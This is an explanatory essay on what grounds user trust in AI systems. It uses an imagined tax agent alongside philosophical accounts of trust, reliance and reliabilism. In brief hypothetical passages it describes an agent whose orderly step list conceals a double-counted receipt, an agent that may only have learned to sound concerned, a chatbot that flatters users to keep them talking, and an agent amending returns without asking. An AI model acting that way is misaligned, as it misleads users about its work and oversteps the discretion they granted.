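# What Grounds User Trust in AI Systems: Disclosure of Knowledge, Behaviour and Experience

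## The three kinds of evidence a user can have

User trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attitude of people who rely on an AI system to do something for them and stand to lose if it fails. The system may be a chatbot, which answers questions, or an agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and computer scientists study this attitude. Much of their work aims to help people rely on a system where it works and not rely on it where it doesn't.

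Trusting automation too much or too little caused problems long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research builds on, describes cases of each. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

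### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and transparency

Trust, in the everyday sense, is an attitude of counting on someone or something to do a task when their failure could harm you. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires more than this, and therefore about whether a machine can be trusted at all.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, whatever one's attitude to it. Lee and See note that an operator can trust an automatic controller and still do the job by hand because there is no time to switch the controller on. People also rely on systems they say they distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice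 from either. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer use from a trust questionnaire, or trust from usage figures.

Trustworthiness is the property of a system, or of its makers, that makes the system deserve trust for a given task. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, stress that trustworthiness does not produce trust by itself, since users have to grant trust and may misjudge the system. Trust also depends on the task. In their example, someone may reasonably expect accurate medical advice from a medical support system without expecting sound legal advice from it.

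Transparency means giving users, or outside checkers, information about how a system works, what it holds and what it has done. Designers often present it as the way to build trust. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discussed trust in some detail, and 108 of them discussed it in connection with transparency or explainability. Many assumed that disclosing more would build trust, but the experimental results in the papers left it unclear when that happens and for whom. The assumption also fails to distinguish between increasing people's trust in a system and making that trust better founded. Disclosure might do either, and it can increase trust without making it better founded.

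### What users have to go on

Knowledge disclosure shows users what information a system has stored or draws on, and its confidence in its answers. A chatbot that searches the web links to the pages it used for its answer. Some chatbots keep details about the user from one conversation to the next, such as her job or her children's names, and let her read and delete them on a settings page. Researchers have tried many other displays, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes studies that gave people confidence scores, explanations, or warnings that a result was uncertain.

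Behaviour disclosure shows users what a system did. For example, a coding agent displays the commands it ran and the lines it changed. This can be an action log, which the software around the agent records as each step happens, or a self-report, which the agent writes about its own work, often as a summary at the end. Users may not be able to tell which one they are seeing.

Published test results are also a form of behaviour disclosure, because they record what a system did on other tasks. A taxpayer who wondered whether AI models know tax law could look up *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models. On 1 September 2026 the best model on the list, Muse Spark 1.2, had an accuracy of 80.38%. That is useful to know, but she can't tell from it whether the model will answer her own question correctly.

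Experience is what users learn and feel from using a system, including the successes and failures they notice. For example, a student might catch a chatbot giving a wrong date, or a programmer might find after a month that an agent's code mostly runs. Experience also includes what other users tell them, such as a neighbour's recommendation. Lee and See point out that trust often starts from reputation and gossip, before a person has had any contact with what they are asked to trust.

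Unlike the other two kinds of evidence, experience is often about how pleasant the system was to use. Business Today's *Using ChatGPT or Claude to file your IT return?* (2026) reported that Indian taxpayers were praising the chatbots for simplifying a complicated process, while experts worried about accuracy, privacy and compliance. A user can tell immediately that the process is easy, but she needs the right answer from another source to know whether the return was accurate. If she already had that answer, she would have little need for the chatbot.

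### One tax return

Tax is a good test case because errors cost money, most people cannot easily find them, and people already use AI to prepare their returns. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to handle nearly every part of preparing an individual US return. In the same week, Cutajar (2026) complained to fellow accountants in *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes* that nobody was checking the work.

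Joan, an imaginary taxpayer, is 67 and single. She has a part-time job, gives piano lessons, and last year began to draw Social Security, the US state pension. An AI agent prepared her two previous returns and has now prepared a third. Before she signs, it shows her the tax rules it used, with links to the official text (knowledge disclosure), and a list of the steps it took (behaviour disclosure). She also remembers that the two earlier returns drew no complaint (experience). All three kinds of evidence are favourable, but she could still be wrong to trust the agent.

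An agent can cite the correct rule and still misapply it. US law taxes at most 85% of Social Security benefits, and a worksheet gives the exact share. Joan received $24,000 in benefits and had $40,000 of other income, so the worksheet makes $19,800 of the benefits taxable. The agent links to the correct rule beside its figure but applies a flat 85%, which comes to $20,400, so Joan pays tax on $600 too much. This mistake is realistic. The Finance Buff, a personal-finance site, has a test question for AI models in which the taxable share is slightly below 85%, to check whether they work it out.

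Tests on tax work have shown that AI models can know a rule and still fail to apply it. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave the leading models of mid-2025 all the information they needed to calculate a set of simplified federal returns, and they got fewer than a third right. They misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. Newer models reach 60 to 90% in evaluations of tax and other professional work, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but question-and-answer tests are easier than returns. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxBench*, still under development in July 2026, is based on the premise that a useful agent must also notice what information is missing, choose the right rule and apply rules in the right order.

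The list of steps can mislead Joan in a different way. One line reads "added up receipts for piano lessons and entered the total as business expenses". The agent did this, but it counted one $310 receipt twice because Joan had uploaded both a photograph and a scan of it. The line doesn't show the error, and every later step uses the wrong total without making a further mistake, so the list looks orderly. To find the error, Joan would have to go back to the receipts, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

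AI models are known to make errors that carry through a tax return. In its 2026 benchmark, which included GPT-5.4, the company micro1 found that models copied single figures from tax forms correctly about half the time and had more trouble when they had to use those figures in later calculations. Even professional testers do not always grade the steps. In its test of agents that do corporate tax research, Vals AI publishes the full sequence of tool calls but scores only the final answer and whether the cited sources are real.

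The remaining evidence, two years without hearing from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, probably reassures Joan most. The IRS accepts most returns as filed. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* reports that by the end of the 2025 fiscal year the IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023, or about one in 280. Suppose that both of Joan's earlier returns contained a mistake that only an examiner would find, and that each had this average chance of being examined. The chance that neither was examined is 0.9964 × 0.9964, or about 99.3%. She would also have heard nothing if both returns had been flawless. The true difference between the two cases is probably somewhat larger, since the IRS selects some returns by computer screening and a faulty return may be more likely to stand out. But it would have to be very much larger for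 two years of silence to be strong evidence that her returns were correct.

The IRS's silence is evidence against some kinds of error. Its *Compliance presence* explains that the agency checks returns for arithmetical and clerical mistakes before it pays refunds, and compares them with the forms that employers and other third parties send in. A wrong wage figure would quite likely have brought Joan a letter, but an error over a receipt for sheet music would not, because no third party reports it. The IRS could also still audit her return, since it can generally include returns from the last three years in an audit.

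Joan's new return may be correct in every line, but the links, the list and the memory would seem much the same to her if it contained errors.

### Two older schemes

Research on trust in AI relies heavily on two earlier schemes that describe what people look for in a person or thing they trust.

The older account comes from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. They trace it to three perceived qualities (ability, benevolence and integrity) and the truster's general readiness to trust. Their example is a young employee assessing a possible mentor. A mentor who knows the profession and the company is able to help her, but won't necessarily do so. A record of honourable dealing is evidence of his integrity,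 but he may still feel no attachment to her and use what she tells him about her mistakes for the good of the firm. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could damage her career.

Lee and See adapted this kind of scheme to machines, with performance, process and purpose as the three bases of trust. They also matched these bases to the earlier terms. Joan's evidence fits into their scheme as follows.

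| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on automation | What Joan has |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skills that count in a specific domain | Performance: what the automation does and has done, and how reliably | Two earlier returns without complaint |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the truster accepts | Process: how the automation works, and whether its method suits the situation | The rules it cited and the list of its steps |
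| Benevolence: wanting to do the truster good | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether this use is one they intended | Nothing |

The schemes match the three kinds of evidence only loosely, because the schemes sort beliefs about the trusted party, while the kinds of evidence differ in where the user's information comes from. Behaviour disclosure fits two rows, since a list of steps bears on process and a table of test scores bears on performance. Knowledge disclosure is even harder to place. The rules on Joan's screen suggest both a sound process and ability. Lee and See also count openness as part of process, so showing the rules may win trust even if the agent then misapplies them.

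The cell in the last row is empty because Joan has seen no evidence of why the company built the agent or whether it had returns like hers in mind. People tend to fill such gaps by inference. Lee and See describe how someone who has watched a machine perform infers how it works, and from that what its designers intended. Joan may infer from two quiet years that the agent's method is reliable, and from this that the company is careful. She would then hold three favourable beliefs about the agent, all resting on the same weak observation.

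This problem gets worse over time. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, when an act of trust turns out well, the truster thinks better of the other party's ability, integrity or benevolence, and this affects the next decision to trust. That is a sensible way to learn when the truster can see the outcome, as a manager can after giving an employee an important task. Joan never saw whether her returns were correct. She took the absence of a letter as a good result, and a third year without one would raise her trust again whether or not the agent had made the same mistake three times.

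Everett and colleagues observe that a system can seem more or less trustworthy than it is. People form their impressions from limited cues, which may include a neat list of steps or a row of official links. The question is therefore whether each thing Joan has in front of her gives her a reason to trust the agent with this return, or only a feeling of trust.

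## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would say that Joan can rely on her tax agent, as she relies on a calculator or a chair, but cannot trust it, whatever it shows her. In their view, a person can trust only someone who has motives or can make commitments. Other philosophers think that people trust objects every day. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "trust", but it also affects what Joan should look for. If trust depends on motives, then a correct citation, an orderly list of steps and a high test score all leave out something she needs to know.

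### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that it is goodwill. Someone who trusts other people relies on their goodwill towards her, whereas someone who merely relies on them may be counting on their habits or fear. In Baier's example, someone has deliberately poisoned food in a shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there and count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. These customers rely on their fellow shoppers' fear but no longer trust them.

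Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how people can reasonably react to a failure. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were never depending on his goodwill. People who trust someone do depend on that person's goodwill, so they can be betrayed. Baier adds that trust usually gives the other party limited discretion over something the truster values. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he means it kindly. A tax agent that amended Joan's earlier returns without asking her would also overstep.

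Even trust between people may not require goodwill. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen recalls the philosopher Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any goodwill. According to Nguyen, most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill but kept her idea that the possibility of betrayal is the sign of trust.

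Karen Jones also included goodwill in her 1996 account of trust. She described trust as an affective attitude, a feeling of optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence that need not include a belief that they will come through. The trusting person expects the other to be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on her", as quoted in Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020). This test is more specific than Baier's. A neighbour passes it if she returns the garden tools because she knows you need them on Saturday, but not if she returns them because they clutter her hall.

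Optimism is a feeling, so it also affects how people interpret evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones's claim that it "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another", which leaves a trusting person open to being fooled. Joan may be interpreting evidence this way when she takes the tax authority's silence as good news. Optimism can also outlast trust, which is a difficulty for Jones's view. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an encyclopedia article, gives the case of someone who lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender may have stopped trusting the borrower years ago but can still be hopeful.

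The political scientist Russell Hardin thought trust could rest on self-interest instead of goodwill. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he held that we trust someone when we think it is in their interest to take our interests seriously, typically because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, since their interests then contain ours. The book opens with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer regularly lends official funds to a merchant, who always returns them with something extra. When the officer is about to lose his post, the merchant denies ever having received any money. The merchant had a reason to be honest only while he expected more loans. Hardin's test is therefore whether the other person has a lasting reason of their own to look after our interests.

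Katherine Hawley's account of trust, published in 2014 and developed in later work, is based on commitments and leaves out motives altogether. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Distrust involves the same belief without the reliance. Neither attitude makes sense without a commitment. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on him, but you would have no complaint if he brought less one day. If the two of you enjoy eating together and he tells you what he plans to bring tomorrow, he begins to have a commitment, and you could reasonably expect an apology if you went hungry. By the same test, a doctor who never committed herself to prescribing opioids does not deserve distrust for suggesting another treatment, according to *Prof. Katherine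 Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a University of St Andrews page about Hawley's work.

All four of these accounts concern trust in someone who can have motives or make commitments. Nguyen thinks there is another form of trust, which people can have in a rope, the ground or their own memory, and which consists in no longer questioning whether the thing will do its job. He analyses it as a disposition to accept immediately that the rope, for example, will hold, together with a disposition to deflect doubts about accepting this. People can still reopen the question, but that takes stronger reasons than would be needed to count against the belief in an open-minded inquiry.

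A novice climber and an expert can rely equally on the same rope, but only the expert trusts it in Nguyen's sense. The novice keeps testing the rope and telling herself it is safe, while the expert concentrates on the climb and gives the rope no thought. Nguyen stopped trusting other drivers in this way after one lost control and hit his car head-on. He relied on them as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. An account of trust based on goodwill has trouble explaining this change.

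Nguyen thinks the word "trust" covers more than one attitude, and that a person can have one without another. So he does not want to replace the other accounts.

### The category-error argument

A category error is the mistake of applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what colour a number is. Several philosophers think that talk of trusting AI is a mistake of this sort. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

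1. To trust someone, as opposed to relying on them, is to count on them to act out of goodwill or because of a commitment.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and cannot make commitments.
3. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Ryan used a version of this argument against an expert group advising the European Commission. The group had proposed that people should trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He collected five conditions from the main accounts of trust. The person who trusts must have confidence in the other party, believe it competent, be vulnerable to what it does, be open to betrayal by it, and think it has the right sort of motive. He accepted that AI can meet the first three. A passenger can be confident that a self-driving car will get her home, the car may be competent to do it, and she will be hurt if it crashes. But in his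 view the car cannot betray her, since it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions.

AI does satisfy one account of trust, which Ryan calls the rational account. On this account, trust is a prediction that the other party will do the task, whatever their motive. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, not trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that systems that help doctors make decisions can be reliable but cannot be trustworthy.

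Ryan had practical reasons for insisting on the distinction. If people speak of trusting a machine, they may come to think it has feelings, and the company that built it may find it easier to avoid blame. These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't show the premises are true. A company could also avoid blame by saying its customers had only relied on the product.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems.

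### Does trust need a motive?

Nguyen's account directly challenges the first premise. If climbers can trust ropes, trust does not always need a trustee with motives. Some philosophers reply that talk of trusting a rope is only a figure of speech. Nguyen answers that, even if it were, people would be using it to describe something real. After an earthquake, people still have to rely on the ground, but many say they no longer trust it, and their unease can last for weeks. *Hinge trust*, a 2025 paper by Coliva, goes further and treats trust in objects and in one's own senses as more basic than goodwill or commitment, because people need it before they can form justified beliefs about anything.

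Other philosophers recognise two kinds of trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will do the task, and affective trust, which also includes the expectation that they ought to do it. Only affective trust can be betrayed, but Faulkner counts both as genuine. Ryan's rational account looks much like Faulkner's predictive trust, though Ryan does not count it as trust. Ryan's argument is weak here because its first premise settles by definition whether it is trust.

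Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the premise in a different way. They want to keep the distinction between trustworthiness and mere reliability, but think goodwill is too human a standard for trustworthiness. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and answer yes or no, without supposing that it has goodwill.

Simion and Kelp also doubt that Hawley's account can be adapted to machines. An AI system doesn't strictly commit itself to anything, but one might say that it has commitments through its design, so that a system for diagnosing cancer is committed to finding tumours because its designers meant it to. If the design is so bad that the system cannot recognise the simplest kind of tumour, the system still works as designed and so keeps all its commitments, but no hospital should call it trustworthy. Hawley held that people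 can take on further commitments by entering a role, as a doctor does. Simion and Kelp reply that this doesn't solve the problem for the design-based version, because only particular products have design plans, not the general kind "cancer diagnostic AI". They add the case of a self-driving car that accepts no destination, and so never breaks a commitment but is useless.

They propose that being trustworthy for a task means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligation to do it. Artefacts get obligations from their functions. Choi explains in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, a comment on their paper, that an AI system is obliged to do a task if that task is its design function or its etiological function. An etiological function comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals by pumping blood, which is partly why hearts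 still exist. A heart that does not pump blood is malfunctioning. Similarly, a diagnostic system that misses simple tumours could be failing in its obligations even if it follows its design, provided systems of its kind exist because they find tumours.

*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a published reply, objects that a trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Ryan could accept most of this view, which requires the machine only to be reliable and assigns the moral part of trustworthiness to the humans.

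The function-based account also has trouble with systems whose function isn't to serve the user. A chatbot may stay on the market because people enjoy talking to it and come back. If this history determines its function, then its function is to keep people talking, and it would be trustworthy for that task when it did so by flattering them. Simion and Kelp can reply that this doesn't make it trustworthy as a source of tax advice, since they tie trustworthiness to particular tasks. But Joan would then have to know which function her agent has, and she may not be able to learn this from its advertising. The account may also leave no difference between being trustworthy and being reliable. A good washing machine fulfils its functions dependably too, but most people would call it reliable, not trustworthy.

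*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) offers a further reason to speak of trust. Manzini and colleagues accept that it may be a category error to trust an AI system on the assumption that it has inner motives. But they point out that reliance, as philosophers usually describe it, means predicting something that behaves with law-like regularity. Advanced assistants are complex and opaque, and they can depart from the goals of their users and even their developers. Since uncertainty is an essential part of trust, the paper concludes that the concept can apply to these assistants.

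This is a good objection to treating an assistant like a hammer, but it doesn't show that the assistant can be trusted. Uncertainty may be necessary for trust, but it cannot be the whole difference between trust and reliance, because people also rely on things they cannot predict well. They plan weddings around the weather, for example, without trusting it in Baier's or Hawley's sense.

### Does an AI system have motives?

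The second premise was easier to accept in 2020 than it is now. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks such as predicting disease or detecting insurance fraud, and set general AI aside as speculative. A current assistant that can prepare a tax return, plan a holiday and comfort someone after a bereavement is not narrow in this sense. That range of abilities doesn't show that the assistant has motives, but Ryan's argument would need a new defence to cover it.

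Jones, whom Ryan cites in support, had already allowed for trust in artificial agents. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as writing in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She wanted to define having a will broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. If a government department can have goodwill in the relevant sense, a will does not require a single mind with feelings, and it is less obvious that software could never have a will.

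Manzini and colleagues are more cautious. They use "agency" only to mean that an assistant can carry out a sequence of actions towards a user's goal without detailed instructions for each one. They note that it is not obvious that assistants can have intentions. An assistant could have this kind of agency without having goodwill.

### Trust in the makers

A third response is to accept both premises and try to show that the conclusion is harmless. Perhaps people who say that they trust an AI system actually trust its makers. Duenser and Douglas describe this as the "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Trusting the makers is not a category error, because they are human beings with motives and commitments.

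Trust in developers, whether or not they deserve it, cannot account for everything people mean when they say they trust a device. Nguyen uses the example of an old climbing rope. The climber has to decide whether the rope is still safe after years of use and abuse, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't settle that. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how they work. Joan is in a similar position, since the agent may have counted one receipt twice even if the company sincerely wants her return to be right.

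Trusting the company behind an AI system, rather than the system itself, can also raise the question of whether this is trust or only reliance. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, explains that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, trust in a company is not clearly more than reliance on it, and people who trust a machine through its maker have gained less than they hoped.

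### Three hard cases

Two people with quite different views of trust can agree that an ordinary friend can be trusted and a hammer only relied on, but they disagree about a rope, a hostile accountant and an assistant trained on a statement of values.

Baier, Jones, Hardin and Hawley would all say that climbers only rely on a rope, because it has no goodwill, interests or commitments. Hawley says that when a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner may be disappointed, but it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed. Nguyen holds that an experienced climber does trust the rope, and that the sense of betrayal when it fails resembles what people feel when their own hands or memory fail them. He doesn't claim that anyone should blame the rope. The function-based account seems to imply that a sound rope is trustworthy, which some readers will find sensible and others will take as a sign that the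 account is no longer about trust.

Suppose Joan takes her tax return to an accountant she has never met. He dislikes clients like her and would be pleased if she were in trouble, but he prepares every return correctly because he is afraid of losing his licence. Joan knows all this. On Baier's account she can only rely on him, since his fear is compatible with ill will. She cannot trust him on Jones's account either, because he isn't moved by the thought that she is counting on him. Hardin would probably agree that she can only rely on him, since he cares about the licensing board and has no wish to keep her as a client. On Hawley's account, however, Joan can trust him to keep the commitment he made to her when he took the job. For Nguyen, whether she trusts him depends only on whether she has stopped checking his work.

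This case counts against motive-based accounts as guides to action. If Joan wants a correct return, she should prefer this accountant to a kind one who makes mistakes. The case also shows why motives matter in the long run. If the board stopped its inspections, he would lose his only reason to do good work, and she could not have foreseen the change from his past returns.

The last case is an assistant trained on a written statement of values. Some developers write down how an assistant should behave and why, then train the model to behave that way. Suppose the statement for Joan's agent requires it to care about her real interests and admit its mistakes, and the agent usually acts as if it does.

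Baier and Jones would want to know why the agent acts that way. One could tell it that Joan has no savings to pay a penalty, and see whether it checks her receipts more carefully. If it did, it would be responding to her counting on it, which at least outwardly is what Jones describes. But the agent might have learned only that people give higher ratings to answers that sound concerned. Ryan would say that without feelings there is nothing more to find. Someone who reads "will" as broadly as Jones did could call the response a kind of goodwill if it is stable and not just for show.

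On Hawley's account, the developer arguably makes a commitment to Joan about the agent's behaviour by publishing the statement. It is less clear that the agent makes a commitment when it tells her it will look for duplicate receipts, because it may not remember the promise and cannot make amends for breaking it. On the function-based account, the statement could make honesty part of the agent's design function, so a misleading report would count as a malfunction and not just a disappointment.

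Nguyen's form of trust doesn't depend on the statement, but the training may well produce that trust, because it is easier to stop questioning an agent that sounds considerate. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which human-like behaviour offset the trust that machines lost through low reliability. The training might therefore make Joan trust the agent more without making it better at adding up receipts.

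### What a user would need to be shown

The accounts imply different things about what Joan would have to find out before she signed her return.

| Account | What she would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Baier: goodwill | That the agent wishes her well, or at least that she has no good reason to expect ill will or indifference |
| Jones: optimism about being counted on | That the agent works differently because she depends on it |
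| Hardin: encapsulated interest | That someone has a lasting reason of their own to get her returns right |
| Hawley: commitment | That someone has undertaken to get the return right and tends to keep such undertakings |
| Simion and Kelp: function | That preparing correct returns is what the agent is for, and that it does so dependably |
| Nguyen: not questioning | Nothing, if she only wants to trust it; to trust it sensibly, that it is reliable enough for her to stop checking |

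Joan can easily get some of this information by checking in the terms of service whether the company takes responsibility for errors in its figures. If it disclaims all responsibility, she has little commitment to count on, however well the agent usually works. A guarantee that the company will pay for mistakes supports trust on Hawley's account because it is a commitment, and on Hardin's because it gives the company a reason to avoid mistakes. The evidence Joan already has includes none of this information.

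By Baier's standard, a person can reasonably trust without proof of goodwill, as long as she has no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. An AI system without feelings could not wish Joan harm, but it would be indifferent to her. Anyone who accepts Ryan's second premise has good grounds to expect that indifference, so the system would not meet Baier's standard.

Judging an agent's reliability takes a different kind of evidence from judging its motives. To judge reliability, Joan could ask how many of the agent's last thousand tax returns for people in her situation were correct. If 990 were, she would have a good idea of the risk of an error, and it would not matter why the agent got them right. But she would learn almost nothing about its motives from that figure, because an agent that cared about its users and one that was simply good at tax could both have achieved it.

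Joan could tell the two apart only by seeing what the agent does when her interests conflict with someone else's. Suppose the company earns a commission on insurance against tax audits, and Joan asks the agent whether she needs it. If she doesn't and the agent says so, she learns something about whose interests it puts first that she couldn't have learned from a thousand ordinary returns. She still wouldn't know whether it had made a mistake in her return, such as counting her receipt twice.

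## What makes trust justified, and how calibration is measured

If Joan learned that her agent had got 990 of its last 1,000 similar returns right, most people would say she was justified in trusting it. They might mean that she had good evidence, or that the agent really was good at the job. Often both are true, but either can be true without the other.

### Two senses of justified trust

Manzini and colleagues distinguish two senses of "justified" trust in a footnote. Trust is justified in the evidential sense when a person's evidence supports the belief that the system is trustworthy, and in the factual sense when the system actually is trustworthy. Although they think the facts are what ultimately matter, they use "justified" in the evidential sense because people have to act on the evidence they have. Trust in a system that is in fact trustworthy can then be called "well placed".

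Trust can be justified without being well placed. Suppose Joan reads the figure of 990 in 1,000 in an independent tester's report. The night before she signs, the company switches the agent to a cheaper model that often misreads receipts, without telling anyone. Her trust is still justified, because her evidence is as good as a taxpayer could expect, but it is no longer well placed.

Trust can also be well placed without being justified. Suppose her neighbour Tom used the agent a month earlier, when it still got 99% of returns right, and trusted it because its logo reminded him of his old bank. He was lucky, since he would have trusted a bad agent with the same logo just as much.

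Evidence can permit trust without requiring it, and Manzini and colleagues ask only that it permit trust. By this standard, Joan could be justified in signing the return based on the tester's report, even if she could also reasonably pay an accountant to check it first.

A single answer can be right by luck even when the person who believes it has good reasons. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) uses the example of a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. Joan's agent could have been right in the same way. Its flat 85% was wrong for Joan because her other income was about $700 too low for the maximum to apply. If she had earned another $1,000, the same faulty method would have given the correct figure.

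### Warranted trust

Tom's reason for trusting the agent had no connection with how well it worked. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of warranted trust on this connection. In the paper, trust is always about a contract, which is any specific behaviour that a user counts on, such as giving correct answers or treating applicants of different races equally. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, which means that a change in the system's ability to keep the contract would change the user's trust.

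Their example is a system with a well-designed screen. Projects with large budgets tend to have both better screens and better models. But a user who trusts the system because of its screen would keep trusting it if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails her.

The definition suggests an experiment. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, then change how good it is, for example by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right. Then they measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

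The tax authority would probably write to Joan about a wrong wage figure on her return but not about a receipt counted twice. Her trust is therefore at least partly warranted for wages, but not for receipts.

This definition is stricter than ordinary standards of evidence. If products with good screens tend to have good models, a customer choosing between two unfamiliar products could reasonably consider their screens. But she can't use the screen to judge which of the system's answers are right, because it looks the same whichever answer it displays. The screen would also stop being evidence about the product if companies with weak models learned that a good screen was enough to win customers.

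### Justification without inspection

Nobody, including the engineers who built the agent, can follow every computation behind Joan's return. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) discusses the same problem for computer simulations, such as models of how influenza spreads. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, it calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. The person may have no access to the steps, or there may be too many to check. If justification required checking each one, nobody would be justified in believing the result of a large simulation.

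Their solution is computational reliabilism, which adapts a general theory of justified belief by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is only luck. For computers, the theory becomes:

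> If a person's belief in a result comes from a reliable computer simulation, the belief is justified.

The person doesn't have to know how the simulation works. However, Durán and Formanek expect researchers who call a method reliable to give reasons, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the real world
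- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge.

They regard verification and validation as strong support, and expert knowledge alone as weak support because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the theory to algorithms in general and treats reliability as a propensity to be right, not just a good track record. A reliable algorithm would therefore usually be right in suitable cases it has not yet been used on.

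The main objection to the theory concerns rare but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates it with a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect. One false identification hardly changes the program's success rate, but could help convict an innocent person. Humphreys argued that a single such error can be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable. If so, reliability depends on how bad the errors are as well as how many there are.

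Durán replies that it matters whether the error was random or systematic. A random error is bad luck and doesn't show that the program is unreliable. Running the program again under similar conditions can often settle which kind it was, since the same serious error is very unlikely to occur twice by chance. If the error is systematic, people had poor grounds for calling the program reliable and should revise them. In one of his cases, a system that looks for drug misuse flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody assessing the system had considered whether it could tell the pets' prescriptions from her own.

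This reply explains how to correct a judgement of reliability after an error is found, which doesn't help the person harmed by the first error. Running the program again isn't always possible either. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because of software that had worked on Ariane 4, and Durán accepts that his test for randomness doesn't suit this case. Joan could run her return twice, but an agent that always counts a photograph and a scan of the same receipt as two receipts would give her the same wrong total both times, and the agreement might reassure her.

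Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the success rate a process needs to count as reliable rises with the moral stakes, so a robot that maps radiation for the police has to be right very often. They also argue that reliability belongs to the user and the system together. If the robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take the label as certain and form an unreliable belief, while a user who knows the system's limits stays cautious and can form a reliable one.

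Joan must also work out which success rate applies to her, a question philosophers call the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of a writer who believes he is looking at a computer. The process that produced his belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception at that particular place and time, and each of these could have a different success rate.

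Suppose that 95 of every 100 clients with Social Security benefits have enough other income to reach the 85% maximum. The agent's flat rule is then 95% reliable if we describe the process as handling all clients with benefits, but always wrong if we describe it as handling clients below the maximum, such as Joan. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* observes that the background statistics of a field can almost guarantee that an algorithm is reliable. That would be true here, although the agent never does the calculation that the law requires.

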